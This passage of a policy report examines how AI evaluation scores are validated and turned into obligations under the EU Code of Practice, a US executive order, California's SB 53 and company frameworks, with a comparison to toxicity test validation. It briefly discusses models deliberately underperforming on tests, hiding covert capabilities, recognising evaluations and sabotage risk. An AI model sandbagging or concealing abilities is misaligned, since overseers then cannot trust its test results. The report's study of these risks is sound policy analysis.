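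They also criticise one step in the cyber template, where the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. The missing argument matters because evidence of good monitoring supports the claim that the developer would notice a new attack and respond, which is different from the claim that the model would not enable one.

The established methods may not transfer easily to AI, however. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) notes that safety engineers usually assess a system in its intended use and under specified conditions, not under deliberate misuse. The cyber template is entirely about misuse, and people can use a general-purpose model almost anywhere. Developers also understand much less about why their models work than aircraft engineers do about wings, so AI safety cases will probably have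 to rely more on tests for now.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Safety cases would then rest on unprincipled judgements, and commercial pressure could lead reviewers to approve dangerous models. If Westover is right, a safety case cannot justify releasing such a model, but a validity argument can still support restricting it, because showing that a score of 56% is good evidence of danger does not require showing what would make the model safe.

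## What current AI rules and company frameworks require

None of the main rules for advanced AI models requires anyone to justify every step from a test score to the obligation it triggers. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. It requires developers to show that their tests are rigorous and to justify going ahead with a model. A US executive order lets officials choose the test and the threshold. A California law mostly requires developers to disclose their approach, but not to defend it.

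The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms that such models in particular could cause. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do this. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety and security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove compliance with the Act, but the European Commission's AI Office uses it to assess developers who sign.

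The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Its powers include requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Tests and tiers in the EU Code

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer can show it, for example, by using large enough samples, keeping test material out of the training data, inspecting what the model did and reporting how often human graders agree. For the hypothetical hacking test, such evidence would cover the scoring link and much of the generalisation link, although the Code does not require tasks to come from a defined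 population.

External validity means that a result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test, which is the extrapolation link. The Code's examples of how to show it are less demanding, because they consist of documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. The developer of the hacking test could write that its practice systems lack the security staff that real networks have. The AI Office would then know about the difference, but not how much it changes what a score of 56% means.

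No separate requirement covers whether a test's tasks measure the intended construct. Developers must use methods appropriate to the risk and must model how the harm could occur, so the AI Office could object that a test measures the wrong thing. But a test of software flaws could meet all the standards in Appendix 3.1 and still be poor evidence about attackers who trick employees.

The Code is stricter about elicitation. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, and give the model the kind of tools it will have in use. xAI ran the MASK test on its coding model without coding software, which probably would not have met the second requirement.

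Developers also have to send the AI Office a report on each model, with all the relevant results and an account of how they scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples would expose a grader that is usually wrong, but they could easily miss a less frequent fault. If a model cheated in a tenth of its runs, the chance that none of the five would show it is

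0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would probably need to whenever a decision depended on the score.

Measure 4.1 covers thresholds. The developer defines risk tiers in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer then has to justify how its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that fail. In the earlier example, the cut score was lowered from 50% to 37% to account for weak elicitation and later improvements.

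The word "measurable" leaves a gap, however. A developer could define a tier as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks without expert help, and justify that definition well. The Code does not expressly require the developer to explain why a score of 50% on a particular test, rather than 40%, shows that a model has reached that tier. The AI Office could still ask for an explanation, since an arbitrary cut score would weaken the overall justification.

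### The justification for going ahead

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of that determination, including the safety margins. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In Toulmin's terms, these conditions are rebuttals.

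Under Measure 7.6, those rebuttals can require a developer to update its report. It must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The measure's examples include serious incidents, better testing methods and developments that undermine the tests' external validity. If researchers found a way of prompting models that added ten points to most hacking scores, a developer that had relied on a score of 45% would have to reconsider its justification. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

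These provisions in effect require something like a safety case, so a developer with strong safeguards could satisfy them while saying little about what its test scores mean. They also deal only with misses, not false alarms. The developer has to show that going ahead is safe enough, but nobody has to show that holding a model back at a given tier prevents enough harm to justify it. That may not matter much while developers write their own tiers, because they already have commercial reasons to avoid false alarms, but it would matter more if the AI Office set the tiers.

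If the AI Office agrees that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends the justification immediately. Officials could then have the argument for up to three weeks before they see the test results behind it, which could make the argument harder to check.

During development, signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests need not meet the standards of rigour in Appendix 3. Their results can lead to a full risk assessment, so they produce trigger scores too. Signatories must justify when they run the tests, but not how they interpret the scores. Missing a risk at this stage is less serious for a model that will be placed on the market, because every such model gets a full assessment before release. If the developer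 is already using the model internally, a missed risk could delay that assessment by months.

### The exemption for similar models

Appendix 2 lets a developer take on lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer need not have the new model tested by independent evaluators, give outside researchers free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also need not provide the six-monthly updates.

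To qualify for the exemption, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant "light-weight" benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer must justify in its report its claim that the model meets these criteria.

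How much validation the benchmarks need depends on how one reads a cross-reference. The developer must run them under Measure 3.2, which refers to Appendix 3, so they seem to need internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and thorough elicitation. But Appendix 3 is introduced as a specification for tests in the full risk assessment, and the Code does not define "light-weight", so a developer could argue for a lower standard. The stricter reading fits the wording of Measure 3.2 better. It also makes more sense, because a low score here removes outside checks that might have shown the score to be wrong.

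The exemption does rely on a comparison between two models, which is usually easier to defend than a claim about level. Chance still makes the comparison difficult. Suppose the reference model scores about 40% on a benchmark of 200 independent tasks. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or about five points, assuming that the two models' results are independent. A new model whose expected score is five points higher would match or fall below the reference model about one time in six. To be 95% confident that the new model is no better, the developer would need it to score about eight points lower. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce these figures, because some of the luck then affects both equally.

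Requiring a pass on every benchmark makes it harder for a more capable model to pass, but it also rejects equally capable models. Without any tolerance, a new model exactly as good as the reference would pass four such benchmarks only about one time in fifteen. The Code therefore allows developers to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which reduces that allowance. A developer has to decide how many points count as minor and how many to subtract for the margin, and can't justify either number without an argument about what the scores mean.

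The comparison's reliability also depends on the reference model. A model qualifies if the developer has completed a full assessment of it or if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. In the second case, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but nobody need have tested it to the Code's standards. An old, saturated benchmark would not show a difference between the two models. The Code therefore requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, but the ones developers rely on most for biological risks are already saturated.

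The Code requires even less for another exemption, which frees a model from the security duties if its capabilities are inferior to those of some model that anyone can download. The reasoning is sound, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the provision specifies no test or margin and requires no specific justification. A model that is worse overall can also be better at one dangerous task.

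### The US executive order

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the score or other threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for that definition.

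Developers can join a voluntary scheme built around this designation. A participant asks the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and works with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

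The order does not require the NSA director to explain why the benchmark measures the right capability or why the threshold is set where it is. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Secrecy makes contamination and deliberate tuning less of a concern, because developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen. But it could also prevent anyone outside government from noticing a grading fault or an unrepresentative set of tasks.

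A false alarm under the scheme does a developer relatively little harm, perhaps a month's delay in sharing a model with partners, and the developer agreed to take part. The argument for the threshold can therefore be weaker than one for keeping a model off the market. Problems would arise if other rules borrowed the designation. The order already gives it a second use by directing officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, local utilities and others get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A benchmark of attacking ability may be a poor guide to which models would help a hospital protect its network, even if it correctly identifies those the government should see early.

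### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

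When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The public therefore learns which tests a company used and roughly what it concluded. But a company could comply fully by stating that its hacking threshold is 50% and that its model scored 45%, without explaining why it chose that test or that threshold.

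The law requires a justification only when a developer makes a material change to its framework. The developer must then publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. A company that drops a numerical limit, as xAI did in 2026, therefore has to give reasons if the change is material, even though it never had to give reasons for adopting the limit.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This rule could apply to a company that declared a model incapable of serious attacks based on a test it knew was weak. It would be harder to use against a company that reported only the score.

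Because the law requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, it may encourage them to be vague. A framework that sets a fixed cut score is easier to break than one that promises an overall judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that commitments in 12 companies' frameworks were already often too vague for readers to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54% on their scale, three times the median score.

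### Company frameworks

The frameworks share a basic pattern, which METR described in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers name dangerous capabilities, test whether a model is approaching them, and commit to stronger security and safeguards if it is. Companies have also accepted in principle that the tests need validating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stated in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that evaluations should accurately measure the capabilities they are meant to assess. The guidance does not require the Forum's members to publish an argument that their evaluations meet this standard.

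Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed scores. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards for each, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it said could miss new risks or be too cautious, and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds. It also dropped a fixed buffer between current models and the thresholds, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

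Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the thresholds but states them in words and leaves the choice of evidence open. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its evidence, its reasoning about each threat, whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and why the benefits justify the risks. It no longer promises unconditionally to adopt the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry at each threshold.

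The reports can resemble the structured arguments that safety engineers use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about the danger of a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A section on limitations considers that this first claim might be wrong, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A reader can see which claim a doubtful test result would weaken. But Anthropic chooses the evidence after seeing the results, and a cut score fixed in advance would prevent this.

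Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to define a construct precisely. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to progress at twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". A trial like METR's, in which people finished one task 1.8 times as fast with a newer model, would not show whether the threshold had been crossed, because, according to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

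On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's statement that it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic did not use a trigger score to decide that the threshold was met, so a rule that required arguments only for scores would not have covered the decision. A forecast also rests on assumptions, and it is at least as open to error as a test.

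OpenAI and Google DeepMind make more use of scores chosen in advance, at least as early warnings. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described two levels of danger, High and Critical, in words. It also set "indicator" scores on automated tests to flag models that may have reached one of those levels. Staff write up the evidence in a Capabilities Report, and an internal advisory group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper testing. A separate report covers whether the safeguards are sufficient. Company leaders receive the written reasoning, and the public usually sees the summary in a system card.

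Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework names "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds set to trigger before a model reaches one of those levels. If a model does reach a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. A model that stays below the alert threshold does not need that safety case, yet the company is then claiming to have ruled out a critical capability. Weak elicitation would do the most harm in these cases.

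The table compares what each regime makes somebody defend. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to their 2025 frameworks.

| Regime | Scoring and generalisation | Extrapolation and construct | Cut score | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer must show internal validity and reproducibility | Developer must show external validity; the construct is covered only indirectly | Developer justifies tiers and a safety margin, but not expressly the test score that marks a tier | Developer justifies going ahead; nobody justifies the cost of false alarms |
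| EU Code, similar-model exemption | Same standard on the stricter reading | Same standard on the stricter reading; benchmarks must be relevant | Reference model's score, with an undefined tolerance | Developer justifies that the model meets the criteria |
| Executive Order 14409 | Officials decide | Officials decide | NSA director decides, with no duty to give reasons | Fixed by the order, for developers who join |
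| SB 53 | Developer summarises assessments and results | No specific requirement | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach and justifies material changes |
| Anthropic | Evidence published in Risk Reports | Argued in Risk Reports | None fixed in advance | Company explains why benefits justify risks |
| OpenAI | Internal Capabilities Report | Advisory group judges, with deeper tests if needed | Indicator scores prompt a judgement | Internal report on safeguards |
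| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | No separate argument promised | Alert threshold set before the critical level | Safety case once a model reaches a critical level |

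## Proposed requirements and what happens when an argument fails

Since 2024, researchers have published several proposals that would make developers justify more of what they conclude from tests. The proposals cover different parts of the argument, and one would halt AI development if the justification is poor.

### What researchers have proposed

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), recommends that policymakers ask what a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the evidence supports the claim. The brief uses the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can do so in other sciences needs more evidence, and the claim that it can reason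 at graduate level is largely unsupported.

They recommend adding this check to US testing requirements. Before anyone deployed an AI system in a critical area such as healthcare, its developer would have to state which claims its evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for them. This would make the developer of the hacking test explain what a score of 56% means, but not why the threshold is 50% or why crossing it should delay a release.

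A reviewer also needs to know how the developer ran the test. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose four standards for evaluations under the EU's AI Act. Three of them, internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, are now in the EU Code. The fourth, portability, requires that other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment. Developers would also hand over the model's answers, examples of the test data, and details of the tools and fine-tuning they used.

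Their list includes the staff hours and calendar time spent on each evaluation, which help a reviewer judge how far to trust a low score. Paskov and colleagues also report that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for how cheaply users could remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people could do with the model after downloading it.

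Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, propose more demanding requirements in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and outside experts would review the justifications. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that testers have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones, and that testers adequately elicited the model's abilities.

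Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions for predictions about future models. Developers often plan to stop when a model shows some early-warning ability. That works only if the warning ability always appears before the dangerous one, and far enough ahead for the next round of tests to catch it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict the size of this gap, and that both abilities could appear at once.

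They think developers could justify many of these assumptions for misuse by people, since testers can hope to anticipate what human attackers would try. In 2024, they saw no way to do so for a model acting on its own, because it might deliberately underperform on tests or find routes to harm that people would miss. They would still have developers run the tests in that case, but not cite the results as evidence of safety.

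Some decisions in a test are choices about which error to risk, not factual assumptions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of Astra. The model sometimes refused a task, so it was unclear whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, choosing to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than missing one.

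How evaluators count refusals can determine whether a duty applies. If a model passes 94 of the 200 hacking tasks and refuses 12, it scores 47% when refusals count as failures and 53% when they count as successes. The right choice depends partly on which error is worse, so better science would not settle it.

Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make value judgements like this. Developers would record each decision and the principles behind it. The Office could then compare companies and question the outliers, but it would not dictate the choices. At present, developers largely decide for themselves which choices to disclose.

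### What a filed argument would contain

Together, the proposals suggest most of what a developer should file. The table lists the fields, with invented entries for an imaginary model that scored 40% on the hacking test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model without extra safeguards against criminal use |
| Construct | Breaking into specified kinds of business network without expert help |
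| Test version | The 200 tasks and grading code as of 1 March; refusals count as passes |
| Elicitation | A version without safety training, fine-tuned on similar tasks; 400 staff hours |
| Assumptions | A model that could break into real networks would rarely score below 50%; more effort would not add ten points |
| Evidence | Scores stopped rising after 300 hours; outside testers reached 42% |
| Known rebuttals | The model might get in by tricking employees, which the test leaves out |
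| Cut-score rationale | The weakest model known to have helped attackers scored 63%; the regulator subtracted 13 points for better tools and sampling error |
| Expiry conditions | Six months, or sooner if a new method adds five points on similar tests |

The cut-score rationale goes furthest beyond the four proposals. Barnett and Thiergart mention thresholds fixed in advance but do not list the choice of threshold among the assumptions to justify. If the regulator set the threshold, it should write the rationale, since the developer cannot be expected to defend someone else's choice.

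A developer should file everything except the evidence before testing starts, and explain any later change. Otherwise, it could wait for the results and then pick whichever rule for counting refusals puts its model below the threshold.

Publishing the whole file could be dangerous, because the rebuttals may describe attacks that nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart would exempt material that could alert malicious actors to new threats. Reviewers would still need to see it, since a developer could otherwise hide its weakest assumption by calling it sensitive.

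### The default when an argument is weak

Many of these validity arguments will be weak, so a rule has to specify whether the duty lapses or applies anyway when an argument fails. The choice affects how much evidence developers will look for.

Suppose a model scores 56%, a delay would cost its developer $20 million, and a further study costing $1 million would establish for certain whether the model is dangerous. In the earlier example with a good test, 53% of the models above the line were dangerous. If the developer pays for the study, its expected cost is

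$1 million + 0.53 × $20 million = $11.6 million

If the duty lapses whenever the argument for it is weak, the developer can skip the study and pay nothing, so it gains from leaving the question unresolved. If the duty applies even when the argument is weak, skipping the study costs the developer $20 million, and running it saves $8.4 million on average.

Real studies are less certain than this one. A developer could run several studies and file only the most favourable, which is another reason to register them in advance. The incentive also disappears if the standard of proof is too high to meet. With these figures, a study is worth paying for only if it has more than a 5% chance of satisfying the reviewer. Below that, the developer would do better to accept the duty or spend the money lobbying against the rule.

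Barnett and Thiergart propose that development stop by default if the developer files no justifications or reviewers find them inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. They also think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule would probably halt work on the most capable models whatever the test results. People who consider that work too dangerous may welcome a halt, but the case for it would rest on how little anyone knows about such models rather than on test scores.

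A default is easier to defend when the duty it imposes is light. Under the cost-based rule described earlier, a light duty should apply even when the probability of danger is low. Doubt alone may therefore justify more testing or better filters, but a long halt needs stronger grounds.

### The delay objection

Requiring regulators to justify the scores that trigger obligations could also help developers avoid those obligations. Every test has weaknesses, and large companies can afford to find them. If a regulator has to answer every criticism before an obligation applies, companies can release dangerous models in the meantime.

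The history of the US Information Quality Act lends this objection some support. Congress passed the Act in 2000 as a short provision in a spending bill, without hearings. It required federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish, and it allowed affected people to request corrections. In a 2004 Washington Post article, Rick Weiss counted 39 petitions with potentially broad effects in the first 20 months. Businesses, trade groups and their lobbyists had filed 32 of them, and environmental and citizens' groups had filed the other seven.

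One petition concerned atrazine, a widely used weedkiller. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had cited evidence that atrazine disrupts hormones in animals such as frogs. In 2002, corn growers and a group led by Jim Tozzi, a lobbyist who had helped write the Act, objected that no validated test for such effects existed. In 2003, the EPA allowed atrazine to stay on the market. Weiss reported that the EPA's decision ruled out hormone disruption as a reason for regulation for the time being, because the government had not settled on a test.

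The petition may not have changed the outcome. The EPA's scientific advisers also thought the evidence on frogs was too inconsistent to settle the question, and in 2007, after further studies, the agency concluded that atrazine does not harm frogs' sexual development. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that it could not determine the Act's overall effect on agencies. The record shows that industry used the Act far more than its critics did, but we can't tell from it how much protection the Act delayed.

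The atrazine case suggests that a general statement that developers bear the burden of proof may not be enough. US pesticide law already required manufacturers to show that their products were safe enough, yet the lack of a validated test counted against the concern about hormones. An AI rule would also have to specify what happens when a particular piece of evidence does not exist.

The best reply to the delay objection is to set different burdens of proof for imposing a duty and for escaping one. To impose a duty, the regulator would need reasonable grounds for thinking that the test is relevant, the threshold is sensible and the duty is worth its cost. It would publish these grounds when it adopts the rule and would not have to prove them again for each model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a broad view of such grounds, recommending that policymakers use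 modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harms.

A developer that wanted to escape the duty would need stronger evidence about its own model. It could still challenge the test, but the duty would apply until the challenge succeeded, so the developer would gain nothing by prolonging the dispute. This arrangement makes sense partly because the developer has the model, the logs and the staff who know how to draw out the model's abilities, while a regulator usually has much less information.

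A bad test could impose duties on harmless models for a long time, and the regulator would have little reason to fix the test. A deadline for answering challenges would help, and so would requiring stronger grounds for heavier duties.

### Anthropic's precautionary default

Anthropic has tried a default of this kind on its own models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that needed full testing kept its existing safeguards only if Anthropic could show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the main threats, and its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's also had to fail to get useful help from a version without safety training. Finally, staff had to forecast how much the results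 might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show all this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These safeguards were meant for models past the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, which at that time also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed that threshold. But Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out the need for ASL-3.

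The safeguards included filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The filters sometimes block legitimate requests, but Anthropic expected them to add only moderately to the cost of computing, so applying the safeguards to a model that didn't need them would have done fairly little harm.

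The default was only one reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model, partly to get practice with them. The case shows that a willing company can follow a precautionary default, but it is weak evidence of how an unwilling one would act.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them, so it had a reason to find out. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

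The incentive to produce better evidence therefore did not settle the question, but the default still determined what happened in the meantime. If the duty had lapsed in cases of doubt, no extra protection would have been required. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic also found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. A precautionary legal default would avoid part of this problem, because a regulator could require the same safeguards from every developer without first proving that a particular model was dangerous. Someone would still have to persuade legislators to adopt it.

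The approach was harder to extend to heavier duties. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promises for higher danger levels partly because a single company might be unable to keep them. It cited a RAND report calling the strictest level of security "currently not possible". If a default requires something impossible, the developer must stop or change the rule. GovAI thought that admitting such limits was better than leaving in place commitments the company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

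Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold can also trigger part of the duty attached to it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case about the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it could explain how it was managing that risk without first settling the dispute about the threshold.

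Halting releases is a much more drastic step than adding filters or writing a report. Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A law that imposed such a pause by default would need to give developers a realistic way to end it.

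### When an argument expires

An argument that a model lacks an ability weakens as people find better ways to use the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore required a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not yet measure how much the improvements added.

The company originally set the interval at three months. In one round, it finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and some of its tests still lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A validity argument that expires too soon may therefore be replaced by one with worse evidence.

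A regulator could instead base the date on how close the model's score is to the cut score. If better tools add about 1.5 points a month to hacking scores, a model at 40% would reach the 50% cut score in just under seven months, and a model at 46% in less than three. Certain events should also end an argument early, such as a criminal using the model in an attack that the developer had said was beyond the model's abilities.

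Once an argument for release expires, the duty should apply again unless the developer files a new argument. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then add safeguards or withdraw the model. But developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so an argument for publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) has to allow from the start for later improvements.

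The regulator's grounds for the cut score also need a review date, because a threshold can remain in force after the danger it was set for has passed. Defenders might, for example, fix the flaws that the test covers. But the duty should not lapse just because the regulator misses the date, or developers would gain by slowing the review.

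## How toxicity tests are validated before regulators rely on them

Toxicologists have had to defend new tests in writing since the 1990s. A toxicity test result can decide whether a company must label a chemical as hazardous, so it works much like a trigger score. For decades, regulators relied on animal tests that nobody had formally validated. Many of those tests remained acceptable because of their long routine use, according to the 2005 *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that now has 38 member countries.

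The demand for formal validation arose when researchers concerned about laboratory animals proposed tests that used fewer animals, hurt them less or did without them. Regulators then had to decide whether a test on cells would detect the same hazards as a test on guinea pigs. In 1996, experts at an OECD workshop in Solna, Sweden, agreed on principles for validating such tests, and the OECD expanded them into its 2005 guidance, Guidance Document 34.

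In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) organises reviews of new tests. Sixteen federal agencies were members in 2018, according to Stucki, Barton-Maclaren and colleagues (2022) in *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*. After ICCVAM makes its recommendations, each agency decides whether to accept the test for its own purposes.

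Under Guidance Document 34, validation means establishing that a test is reliable and relevant for a specific purpose. Reliability includes getting the same results in other laboratories. A relevant test correctly measures or predicts the effect of concern and is useful for its stated purpose. The guidance adds that a test is "never valid in an absolute sense". *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* (van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues, 2022) reproduces this definition. Toxicologists, like educational testers, therefore judge whether a test is valid for a particular use.

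### From a stated purpose to a Test Guideline

A test's developer first states what regulators would use it for, what biological process it measures and how to interpret the results. The purpose affects how much evidence the test needs. A test that only screens chemicals for further study needs less evidence than one that replaces an existing test.

The developer then writes a protocol that another laboratory could follow, including the rule for turning measurements into a positive or negative result. After checking that its own staff get consistent results, the developer transfers the method to other laboratories. *Validation of the Electrophilic Allergen Screening Assay* describes how four US laboratories prepared to try out a test for skin allergies. Three sent staff to train with the developers. Each laboratory then ran ten plates containing only control substances, which gave it a record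 of normal results before the trial began.

In a ring trial, several laboratories test the same chemicals using the same protocol. The organisers label the samples with codes so that staff don't know which ones should test positive, and they set a pass mark. *An international validation study of the IL-2 Luc assay* describes a trial of a test for effects on immune cells. The organisers required at least 80% agreement within each laboratory on five coded chemicals, and at least 80% agreement between laboratories on 25.

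The developer also compares the test's results with what is already known about a set of reference chemicals. This comparison measures the test's predictive accuracy and helps to define its applicability domain, the kinds of chemical and result for which it works. Some tests, for example, can identify harmful chemicals but cannot show that a chemical is harmless. Finally, independent experts with access to all the data review the evidence, and the OECD's member countries decide whether to adopt the method as a Test Guideline.

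Adoption is worth the effort because of the OECD's 1981 agreement on Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a company tests a chemical under a Test Guideline and the OECD's rules on laboratory quality, every member country must accept the data. The OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* explains that this reduces duplicate testing. Each country still chooses which tests to require. Regulators can misjudge a particular study, as EU courts found in the litigation over titanium dioxide.

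### A mouse test for skin allergies

Some chemicals sensitise the skin, so that later contact causes an allergic rash. Companies had tested for this on guinea pigs since the 1930s. The usual tests took about a month, and staff judged by eye how red the skin was. In the local lymph node assay, staff apply the chemical to the ears of mice and measure how much the cells in nearby lymph nodes multiply. If the cells multiply at least three times as much as in control mice, the chemical counts as a sensitiser.

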